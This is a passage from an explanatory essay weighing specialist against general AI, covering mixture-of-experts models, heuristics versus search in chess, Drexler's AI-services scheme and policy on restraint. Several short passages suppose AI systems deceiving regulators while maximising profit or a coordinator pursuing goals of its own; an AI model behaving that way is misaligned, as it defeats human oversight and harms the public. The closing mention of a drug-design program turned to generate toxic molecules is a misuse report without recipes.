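Many large language models are general as a whole but divided inside. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of parallel blocks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and usually only the highest-scoring ones process it. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which "We" goes to experts 1 and 3 and "love" goes to experts 2 and 4. The router and the experts are trained together, and normally nobody assigns a subject to an expert.

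Goldfeder and colleagues regard these models as an acknowledgement that a network can't perform at its best if all its tasks share all its parameters. The evidence mostly suggests that the experts divide the work more finely than by subjects such as chemistry or law. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Jiang and colleagues found little systematic difference in which experts received tokens from different sources, such as computer code and medical papers. They concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* repeats the analysis on a newer model. Some experts were strongly associated with particular sources, but the overall pattern fitted the idea that each expert handles a scattered collection of tiny domains.

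*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the later layers of the model OLMoE-1B-7B. Experts in those layers tend to do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. An expert that closes brackets in physics papers can do the same in economics papers, so practice in one subject trains a part of the network that the other subject also uses. These shared jobs look a lot like the hidden subproblems in Yudkowsky's argument, and they favour the general system.

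The division isn't purely by job, however. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that individual neurons inside experts show both sharing across domains and preferences for particular ones. Part of the sharing comes from tokens that are common in every domain, but the preferences largely persist on those tokens. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), experts 1 and 3 were used more for grammatical tests and experts 3 to 5 more for syntactic tests, so the categories overlapped but didn't use the same experts equally.

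Mixture-of-experts models also weaken the finite-capacity argument. OLMoE-1B-7B has about seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token. Parameters useful only for other subjects therefore add little computation to an answer, although they still take up memory and cost money to train.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the protein-and-laundry system to fall short unless it specialises internally, for example through routing or separate submodels. This exception makes their prediction hard to test, because they could attribute any general system's win to specialisation inside it. A fair test might compare one mixture-of-experts model with a set of separate single-domain models that used the same total resources. If the single model won in most domains, the most likely explanation would be the parts it shares across them.

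### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had defended a version of this view in December 2025 on episode 20 of *The Information Bottleneck*, a podcast co-hosted by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who co-wrote the paper with him. He said that there was no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality was an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

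According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. But he argued that the human brain and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and that such a system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, counting every computable one. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused the two ideas, and claim that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have so little time, memory and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

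Neither argument helps much to predict who would win a contest. An old laptop could play perfect chess with unlimited time and memory, but it wouldn't have either in a match tomorrow. And nearly all the problems that humans can't handle are noise, which specialists can't handle either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines general intelligence more modestly, as the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings. Humans can meet that standard even though they are bad at chess and worse at echolocation.

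Hassabis also said it was amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build 747s. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about skyscrapers and algebra. It is better evidence of generality than the comparison with Turing machines, because people have actually done these things. But a 747 is a specialized machine, like the submersible that dives deeper than the whale.

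### Broad learning before specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to surpass people at anything they can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Despite their paper's title, they don't want engineers to start from scratch in every domain, and they say their argument doesn't make generality bad.

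A system that has to specialise quickly in many tasks needs a lot of general knowledge to begin with. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this to come mainly from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, for example by predicting missing parts. They also favour world models, which let a system simulate the effects of possible actions. They accept Sutton's bitter lesson, so they expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein system, but they think the system would still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

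Supporters of general systems could accept most of this. If a model learns from a huge range of data and then trains on proteins for a week, its success is evidence for both broad and specialized training. The remaining disagreement is whether that last week should produce a separate specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues want to build the strongest specialist for each important domain and connect several of them when a job requires it. *Immediate Thoughts* asks why one system shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry if it is cheap and very good at both.

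According to the paper, such a system probably wouldn't be as good as the specialists. If so, its owner could fine-tune one copy for proteins and another for laundry, and keep the original for everything else. The best system in each domain would then be a specialist, but its makers would have needed a general system to build it.

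## Why fixed rules and learned shortcuts can beat general reasoning

A specialist may also win by using a heuristic, a fixed rule or learned shortcut that gives an answer without comparing alternatives. A letter-sorting machine, for example, reads the postcode and drops the letter into the matching bin. A general system often has no prepared shortcut for an unfamiliar problem, so it has to search, which takes longer because it must compare many possible answers.

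The makers of a specialist system know what kind of problem it will face, so they have a better chance to prepare for it. Some specialists still rely on search, such as chess engines, which search huge numbers of positions. General systems can also use shortcuts, and chatbots answer most simple questions from learned ones.

### An easy problem that looks hard

Suppose a conference has 50 talks, and the organiser has to put each one in the morning or the afternoon. The speakers have sent in demands that each concern two talks, such as "talk 7 or talk 12 must be in the morning". There are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, possible timetables. Checking all of them at a billion a second would take 13 days. With 60 talks, it would take more than 36 years.

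Computer scientists call this problem 2-SAT, and a computer can solve it in time proportional to the length of the list of demands. The shortcut works because "A or B" means the same as "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A". Once the program has placed one talk, it can use these implications to work out where other talks must go.

Take four talks, and let a letter mean that the talk is in the morning. The demands are:

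- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or C
- not C, or D

If the program puts A in the afternoon, "A or B" forces B into the morning, "not B, or C" forces C into the morning, and "not C, or D" forces D into the morning. This timetable meets every request. Now suppose a speaker adds "not C, or not D". With C in the morning, D would have to be in both halves of the day, so A can't be in the afternoon. Putting A in the morning also forces C into the morning, which creates the same conflict over D. The program has therefore shown that no timetable works by following two chains of consequences instead of running 16 trials.

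When a chain ends without a clash, the program can keep its choices and never reconsider them. Every demand that mentions a talk in the chain now holds, because if one half of it had failed, the program would have made the other half true. The remaining demands concern only unplaced talks. With 50 talks, the program therefore follows at most 100 chains. A more refined method, from 1979, draws all the consequences as arrows and checks whether any talk's morning and afternoon settings each lead to the other.

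This shortcut fails if a demand can mention three talks. With "A or B or C", putting A in the afternoon leaves "B or C", which doesn't force anything. The program has to guess, and a bad guess may come to light only after many more guesses. A chain that stops without a clash no longer guarantees that the guesses so far are safe, because it can leave demands like "B or C" unsettled. This version of the problem, 3-SAT, is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of it quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems.

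General methods can do much better than the quadrillion trials suggest. Modern SAT solvers would usually settle 50 talks in an instant, even with three-part demands, and they handle some industrial problems with millions of variables. They search by guessing, but when a guess fails, they work out which combination of choices caused the clash and add a rule against it. They lack the 2-SAT method's guarantee that no list of demands will take unreasonably long.

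A general system could also recognise a 2-SAT problem and use the textbook method. The shortcut gives specialists an advantage only when the general system doesn't know it or doesn't notice that it applies.

### Doing the work in advance

Most of the work behind a heuristic may have happened years before a question is asked, whereas a search starts only once it is asked. Someone who learned the multiplication tables at school can say what seven times eight is without adding up seven eights.

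Working out a rule in advance saves computing time when the same kind of question comes up often. Suppose a delivery company can search for ten seconds each time it needs a route, or spend 1,000 hours of computing on a rule that then gives routes almost instantly. The rule starts to save time overall after about 360,000 routes. A company that plans 10,000 routes a day reaches that point in about 36 days, but for a single road trip, searching is much faster than developing the rule.

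The same choice arises when engineers train a neural network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that the work of finding good behaviour can happen during training or when the trained model runs. Because developers at the time spent vastly more computing power on training a model than on running it, Hubinger and colleagues expected most models to be networks of finely tuned heuristics. This is less true of today's reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before they answer.

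### Speed and predictability

An airbag controller has a few hundredths of a second to decide whether a collision is serious. A fixed calculation on the sensor readings takes the same time in every crash, and engineers can test it on recordings of thousands of crashes. A search might take much longer on some crashes than on others, and even an excellent answer would be useless if it arrived after the driver's head had hit the steering wheel.

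Speed matters even without a deadline, because search uses computation and memory that the system could have used for better heuristics. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* applies this point to the kind of program that training tends to produce. If computing power were unlimited, a short program that searches for good actions could replace a long list of those actions. When computing power is limited, the search may use too much of it, and the best program may be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" that people would struggle to understand.

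A predictable rule also makes predictable mistakes. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. He had learned to exploit a weakness shown by a computer analysis: KataGo often failed to detect that an opponent was slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones, a danger human players would easily have seen. KataGo's search relies on a network to evaluate each position, so searching more positions didn't help when the network was wrong about all of them.

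### Could heuristics alone be enough?

Hubinger and colleagues thought that heuristics learned in training would not be enough for chess, Go and shogi. The best programs for those games all had a hand-written search procedure. They suspected that a network that played chess well without one would have to learn something like a search.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the online discussion of the paper. He expected that, with enough parameters and training (he mentioned all the computing resources in the world), someone could produce a very large bundle of heuristics that played chess well. He claimed that heuristics could reach any level of performance, but he didn't think they would be the most efficient way to get there. Adding a small hand-written search could improve such a system, so he expected the best system for any given amount of resources to combine heuristics with search.

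Another commenter replied with a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to the end of a string that starts empty. After each turn, the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. After ten turns, the first player wins if the code starts with a 1.

This version is easy to beat with a table, because only 1,023 positions require a move. The commenter's alternative, a one-player game that starts from a random string, is much harder to prepare for. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, far too many for any table, and similar codes don't lead to similar results. As far as anyone knows, a player who can't compute the hash can only guess, and wins half the time. Search makes the game simple, since a player who tries both options on the last turn wins 75 percent of the time, and one who tries all eight endings from the last three turns wins 99.6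 percent.

Shah accepted the counterexample and said he had meant realistic tasks, though he didn't yet know how to define them. He later wondered whether a neural network might do somewhat better than chance even at the random version. That seems unlikely unless the network learns to compute the hash, because cryptographers design hash functions to have no pattern that a shortcut could use. For the same reason, the game is weak evidence about medicine or chess, where similar cases often do have similar answers.

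A third participant suggested that machine learning was a realistic task that seemed to need search. Shah answered that people learn reasonably well without search, at least on some definitions of search. The other participant described watching a child play logic puzzles. In a new game, the child used trial and error, going back whenever a move failed. She later began to recognise solutions early, sometimes at first sight, but had to experiment again when the puzzles changed.

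Shah agreed that this looked like search, but said it depended on knowing the rules. In his view, search works well in a new situation only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to, and how good the results would be. A puzzle meets these conditions. Someone asking for a pay rise can't predict how the boss will react nearly as well, and may do better with a few rules of thumb.

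This is a good argument against relying on search in messy domains, but it doesn't show whether heuristics can perform at the highest level where search is possible. Chess is a good test because researchers have measured the same networks with and without search.

### Chess with and without search

A chess engine has to look ahead and evaluate the positions it reaches. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives 30⁴ = 810,000 ways to play the next four moves, counting both sides. Deep Blue reduced this work with a technique called alpha-beta pruning, and Stockfish uses it too. Once the engine finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it skips the other replies to that move. In the ideal case, when it always examines the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only 1,799 of the 810,000 final positions.

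Stockfish's programmers wrote its search by hand, but a small neural network now evaluates the positions. The network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish, which used rules based on human chess knowledge. Its design suits the job unusually well because one move changes only a few squares, so the program can update most of the previous calculation instead of starting again.

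AlphaZero also had a hand-written search, but a much more selective one. Its network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who was likely to win. The search repeatedly followed promising or little-explored moves to a new position, used the network to evaluate it, and updated the average score of every move along the way. During training, the network learned to predict which move the search would choose. Later searches therefore started from better guesses, and a learned shortcut replaced much of the calculation the program had once needed.

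In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace all of the chess engine Stockfish's calculation with learned shortcuts. They collected 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates. The network plays by scoring each legal move and choosing the one with the highest score, with no hand-written search beyond that.

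The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because it also solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles when only 1.33 percent of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. The two ratings aren't directly comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes much more reliably than people do.

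The researchers also held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's searchless network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, with equal time for every legal move | not applicable | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, with the same total time to use as it likes | not applicable | 2935 |

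Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. The version of Stockfish that supplied the training estimates finished 412 Elo points ahead of the network that learned from them, so the network's expected score against it was eight or nine points in a hundred games. The two versions of Stockfish used about the same amount of time per position, but the one that could concentrate on good moves finished 224 Elo points ahead of the one that had to divide its time equally among all moves.

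A better network can make up for a lot of search. Without search, Leela's network came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search. Making the DeepMind network bigger helped less and less. Going from 9 million parameters to 136 million added 234 points, but roughly doubling that added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that further progress might need a better design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which set out to maximise playing strength, supports this. Its network recognises fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can't be dislodged even though it has fewer pieces. Search has trouble with these because looking another ten moves ahead still shows the stronger side ahead on material but no closer to winning. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a more recent Leela network as nearly superhuman without search.

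Shah seems to have been right that networks could play chess very well without a hand-written search, and that adding one would make them better. His claim about heuristics is harder to judge, because these networks may have learned to look ahead internally. The evidence for combining networks with search is stronger, because both networks tested with and without search gained more than 400 points from it.

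### General language models at the board

Language models have improved quickly at chess. In 2025, Kolasani and colleagues rated language models on a scale tied to chess.com, where the average user is rated 611 and Magnus Carlsen is rated 2839. Only OpenAI's o3 came out above the average user. By October 2026, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol were playing like very good club players in the Princeton contest. Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini at 2201 and put the median grandmaster at 2730 in Lichess blitz. If the two scales match, Gemini would score four or five points in a hundred games against such a grandmaster. Grandmasters themselves have no real chance against Stockfish.

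A chess engine stores the board exactly, and hand-written code lists the legal moves, so the engine can't make an illegal one however badly it judges the position. A language model that receives a game as a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are from the text. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of chess understanding, cites earlier research in which models struggled to do this over long games. Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because it had trouble finishing games without illegal moves. They included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was rated 1755 against other programs.

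The type of network language models use doesn't explain why they are bad at chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama language model trained on chess played at a rating of about 2630, estimated from its results against different levels of Stockfish. But chess training doesn't guarantee strong play. In the same comparison, a chess version of GPT-2 from an earlier project lost every game against Stockfish's weakest level because it kept making illegal moves.

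In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) expected general models like GPT-3 to play chess mostly with refined heuristics, perhaps including small pieces of search. Reasoning models can also write out possible moves and replies before choosing. But Stockfish can examine more than a million positions in the time it takes a language model to write a few sentences about one, and it never loses track of the pieces. General models lose to chess engines partly because their heuristics are worse and partly because their search is much slower.

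### Where fixed solutions do best

Chess is almost ideal for fixed solutions. Its rules have barely changed in over a century, so a shortcut that worked last year still works. Nobody disputes who won a game, so training can separate good shortcuts from bad ones. Practice games are also easy to generate, and AlphaZero trained on 44 million games against itself.

A specialist system that can practise quickly can recover from a change in the rules. If the chess authorities let knights move three squares forward instead of two, Stockfish's programmers could change the list of legal moves in an afternoon. The engine's evaluation of positions would be out of date, but the engine could play millions of games under the new rules and train a new network on them. A general system might play the new game better for the first few days.

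Hand-written rules can also cope with change if someone announces it clearly. Tax software keeps up with yearly changes in tax law because governments publish the new rates and programmers enter them. A network that had learned to calculate tax from millions of old returns would keep applying last year's rates until it was trained on new examples.

An unclear score is harder to fix. A website could practise writing headlines millions of times a day and count the clicks, but it would mostly learn shortcuts for getting clicks. More practice would improve those shortcuts, not its ability to tell readers what happened.

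Responding to a new epidemic is difficult because the disease is unfamiliar, people disagree about how to weigh lives against freedom and jobs, and nobody can practise on the real thing. General reasoning may do badly too, but it can start from the facts of the new disease, while a prepared plan is based on an old one. When Covid-19 reached Britain in 2020, the government's main pandemic plan was nine years old and had been written for influenza.

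## Whether many narrow systems can replace one general system

Even if specialist systems outperformed a general one in each of their own domains, some jobs would still cross many domains. Launching a drug takes chemistry, statistics, law and manufacturing, so either one general system does the whole job or somebody has to connect the specialists. The engineer Eric Drexler has made the most detailed case that connecting them would be enough.

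In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls his scheme comprehensive AI services. A service performs a limited task with limited time and resources. For example, the task of Google's translation system is only to translate the sentence it receives, however good it becomes. Services may include agents, which plan and act over many steps, as long as their tasks have clear limits.

A service can perform a narrow task using broad knowledge. Knowledge of chemistry and football helps a translation system, and Drexler sees no danger in giving it that knowledge. A general language model that a company used only for translation would therefore count as a service.

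Drexler's scheme covers every task because some services develop new services. He separates learning from competence, which usually go together in people. Someone who learns chemistry becomes competent at it, but a development service could train a chemistry model without being able to do chemistry itself. Development services could also speed up AI research without any system having to rewrite itself.

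Drexler pictures narrow services covering the range of possible tasks as tiles cover a floor. Software would describe each task and each service with a list of numbers, then send each task to the service whose list is closest to the task's. The online retailer Alibaba already uses this technique to match customers with products. If no service covered a task, a development service would train a system to do it, so the first request would take longer than later ones.

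He concludes that there would be little practical demand for a single agent that can do everything. People want a car driven or a theorem proved, and neither job needs every ability. A general agent would have to contain the equivalent of all the services, plus some way to coordinate them, so combining them would hide the complexity without reducing it. Separate services also let a buyer compare rival designs and have another system check them for faults.

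### One drug, many services

Drexler uses biomedical research to answer a well-known worry, that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. He thinks nobody needs to give any system such a broad task. He doesn't follow the development of a particular drug, but developing a new kidney drug might go roughly like this.

The company's managers ask a planning service which proteins a drug could target. It returns several, with the likely costs, benefits and risks of each, and the managers choose one. A second service predicts the protein's shape. Several chemistry services then propose molecules that might bind to the protein, while others look for signs that a molecule would be toxic or hard to manufacture. Each service stops when it has delivered its results.

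Now suppose no existing service can predict how quickly damaged kidneys would clear the drug from the blood. A development service collects the relevant data, trains a model and tests it. The new model then goes into the catalogue, where other companies can use it too.

Laboratory robots make and test the best molecules, and another service designs a clinical trial. The law requires people to approve the trial, so another service describes its likely effects on patients and points the reviewers to the parts most likely to concern them. If the drug succeeds, separate services run the factory, write the information for doctors and watch for side effects. The developers of the toxicity service use reports of side effects to improve it.

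The managers have the goal of getting the drug to market, and no service is given that task. This is much as it is today, when nobody at a drug company understands every part of the work. But the steps affect one another. A side effect discovered in the trial may require a different molecule, which changes the manufacturing and perhaps the trial as well.

### Jobs that don't split cleanly

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the scheme with Drexler several times and replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

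One reason many narrow systems might not be able to replace one general system is that many tasks don't divide into separate parts. While writing his reply to Drexler, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the reply.

Researchers have since tested something similar by comparing one language model with a team of them. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the first agent has read, and *M* the summary it passes to the next. If the agent writes *M* using only *C*, then

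I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In their experiments, on questions that require combining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams that had the same total number of tokens for reasoning.

The theory assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Real language models tend to make more mistakes as the text gets longer, so a team of fresh agents may have an advantage. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this advantage against the information lost in each handoff. In its example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, and each transaction adds 400 tokens to the text the agent has to read. When the text is *c* tokens long, the agent's chance of handling the next step correctly is e^(−*g*), where *g*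 = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*. Its chance of failing is about 1 percent on the first transaction and 19 percent on the hundredth.

Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions, with a 300-token summary from the previous agent, and each handoff has a 2 percent chance of ruining the job. The example's numbers give these chances of a correct ledger:

| Transactions | One agent | Fresh agent every five transactions |
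|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

If each handoff ruined 10 percent of jobs instead, the team's score on 20 transactions would fall to 55 percent, just below the single agent's. On 100 transactions, the team would still score far higher.

These numbers are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also ran a ledger test with a real model. They measured how much its performance declined on long texts and its losses at handoffs, and predicted that teams would win at 20, 50 and 100 steps. The teams won all three comparisons, and their success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions.

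Ledgers are unusually easy to hand over, because a short note can record the balance and any unresolved entries. A note conveying Ngo's impression of Drexler's ideas would be much harder to write. A drug project probably involves both kinds of work. A chemist can send a list of molecules to the toxicity team, but a decision to abandon the drug may depend on small doubts from every department. So Ngo seems right about some tasks, but splitting becomes more attractive as jobs get longer.

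### What companies deploy

Ngo also argued that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If services needed the same abilities, combining them in one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks without retraining.

The products on sale support him on this point. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. However, the index excludes single-domain agents, so it can't show how common specialists are.

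*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the teams behind 20 agents in real or trial use, and a survey of people who worked on 86 such systems. Of the 20 teams, 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Five fine-tuned models for at least some customers, but four of those teams combined them with off-the-shelf models. Only one team, which worked on scientific discovery, used a model trained with reinforcement learning. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

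Some teams avoided fine-tuning because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. The work that goes into a specialist built on a general model may also be wasted if the next general model is good enough.

Half of the 20 teams combined several models, but often for reasons unrelated to expertise. Some sent easy work to a cheaper model or added a speech model, and at least one kept an old model because a newer one would have disrupted its system. Three teams paired chemistry models with general reasoning models, which is the closest match to Drexler's drug project.

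Teams of copies with different roles are harder to count. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) describes systems with a planner, a solver and a verifier as increasingly common, but gives no figures. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59 percent of systems used more than one model, but only 22 people answered that question. The number of models also doesn't show how many roles a system has, because one model can play several roles and several models can share one.

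Drexler's forecast looks better when judged by the tasks these systems perform. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of steps in advance. For example, one agent that helps doctors get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Across the wider survey, 68 percent of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The typical product in late 2025 was therefore a bounded service with a general model inside it. This fits Drexler's definition of a service but gives little support to the idea that separately trained specialists will replace general models.

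### Interfaces and coordinators

Drexler's services do known tasks, and he expects people to be able to inspect what they pass to each other. Ngo thought this design would make the services uncompetitive, because people don't understand the best ways to organise thinking. He expected a system that learned its own internal divisions to do better, as had already happened on simpler tasks. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial example, since their experts divide the work in ways nobody chose.

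So far, divisions designed by people have worked better than Ngo expected. Anchan and Sen describe how Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six frameworks that automatically organise teams of agents. In almost every case, the frameworks did worse than asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, even though this simpler method often cost less than a tenth as much. On one task with a lot of text, a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automatic frameworks failed. But these frameworks arranged already-trained models. Ngo's prediction was about training the parts and their connections together, which could still work better.

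Something also has to decide which service to use. Ngo argued that an overseer able to combine services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and might need to carry out plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this arrangement, in which one model, the orchestrator, assigned work to a few small specialised agents. On tasks that relied heavily on tools, some of these teams beat much larger single models, even when the larger models had the tools too. This is good evidence for Drexler's view that a well-organised team can make up for its members' small size. But the team's results depended more on the orchestrator's capacity than on the other agents', which supports Ngo's view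 that coordination is the demanding part.

Drexler would divide coordination into services as well. He points out that managing a chemical plant overlaps only slightly with knowing chemistry. This division works for scheduling deliveries, but it works less well when a kidney drug causes liver damage in three patients and someone has to decide whether to lower the dose, redesign the molecule or give up. Whoever decides needs to know enough about each field to choose which specialist to consult and what to ask.

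### How lumpy tasks are

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that Drexler and his critics mainly disagree about the natural size of a service. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson calls a group of tasks a lump if splitting it would be very inefficient. Drexler's scheme is safest if the lumps are small, because a large lump could do serious harm if it pursued the wrong aims.

Hanson compares the question to how large companies grow. Most scholars today don't believe that even unregulated firms would grow into the few enormous ones that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce. A firm tends to make things itself when they have to fit closely with its main decisions or are hard to write a contract for, and it buys the rest. A drug company might design its own molecules but buy its test tubes. Hanson thinks people who expect one huge, unstructured AI are repeating an old mistake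 about both firms and software, since large systems have always needed a lot of internal structure.

The comparison helps predict where services will merge, but it may understate how large they will become. A firm that moves into a new business has to hire and train people, and its managers can keep track of only so much. A company that owns a general model can run a copy of it in every department without retraining it.

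In 2025, a few companies supplied the general models, while many others sold products for particular tasks. Hanson's argument describes the market for these products well, but the market for the models underneath them looks more like the concentrated industries that Marx expected.

### Would anyone still build the general agent?

Rohin Shah, in a review that Hanson quotes, expected services to come first because structured systems need less computing power. But he thought a single general agent would outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one. In fields such as computer vision, training one system to do a whole task had worked better than joining separate parts. Peter McCluskey, another reviewer, worried about the time people would take to check each part of a cancer project. He guessed these checks might delay a cure by hours to months. He couldn't think of a realistic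 case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use a general agent, but the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him.

Someone might also build a general agent from the services by connecting a planner to a program that carries out plans and giving both access to the internet. The combination wouldn't automatically have a long-term goal. The planner could work for an hour and stop, and the other program could carry out one step at a time. But if the owner asked for a plan to maximise profits over ten years, the plan might include deceiving regulators, even though each program had only done its limited task.

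Drexler thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless people actively prevent it, because so many want to. He hopes that powerful AI services will come first and help defend against dangerous agents. The services would have to arrive long enough before the agents, which is hard to count on because the same services could help build them.

The products in Staufer and colleagues' index suggest that demand is already strong for general agents, where one system can do many things. The index includes only products that can pursue high-level goals, adapt to new tasks and do general-purpose work. Of the 30 that qualified, 24 were released or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. These agents usually stop when they finish the user's task, so they are much less worrying than the agents Ngo had in mind.

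### The price of staying narrow

These arguments matter for policy because some people want society to develop powerful narrow AI and hold back from general AI. Holding back gives up little only if narrow systems keep up with general ones. If narrow systems fall behind, a company or country that holds back may lose customers or wars to a rival that builds general AI.

Suppose a general system would earn its owner an extra $1 billion but add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would be better off without the system. But if the owner would suffer only a thousandth of the damage, its expected loss is $10 million, and building the system looks very profitable. If specialist systems earned just as much, the owner would have nothing to gain from taking the risk.

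Karl von Wendt argues for restraint in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, written after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. He accepts that a superintelligent general system could do things no network of specialists could, and that building all the specialists might cost more. But he thinks nobody knows how to control such a system, so its extra abilities are worthless to people until someone does. He argues that specialised machines have already produced a world that would seem magical to a visitor from the seventeenth century, and that specialised AI could cure diseases and speed up science. He expects systems like AlphaFold to do more good than chatbots.

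He also argues that narrow systems are safer by nature. AlphaFold, for example, doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no reason to seek power or avoid being switched off. Some researchers hope that limiting the tasks a model trains on would make it less likely to become a mesa-optimiser, a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own.

This argument is strong for AlphaFold, but most of the services companies were using in 2025 relied on a general model. A ban on general systems would also remove those services, unless it allowed general models to do narrow tasks, in which case the general models would remain.

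In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, and use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to discourage systems that have them all. A chatbot with broad knowledge could therefore remain legal if it couldn't act much on its own. Users would give up less than under a narrow-only rule because they would keep the benefits of broad knowledge, but they would still lose whatever they could have gained from letting the system work alone.

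That loss may grow. Ngo expected companies to stop involving people in decisions once their input no longer helped. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, shareholders might prefer to save the salary and tell the AI to maximise their returns. Drexler agrees that people will hand over decisions where speed is critical, such as in missile defence and financial trading. But he expects leaders to keep control of strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and choosing among them needn't take long.

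The evidence from 2025 fits Drexler's forecast, but the reasons for it are less reassuring. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they limited their agents' freedom mainly to make them reliable. Pan and colleagues think close human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. It could also shrink as agents become more reliable, unless customers or the law require it.

An international agreement would reduce the pressure, since nobody loses much by holding back if their rivals do too. Ngo doubted that governments could keep such an agreement for long. It would be easier to keep if the best specialists were nearly as good as general systems, because governments would gain less by breaking it.

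### Dangerous specialists

A narrow system can be very dangerous in its own domain. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they changed the scoring in a drug-design program so that it sought out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The program didn't need to know anything about war or politics, because the people using it could supply the purpose.

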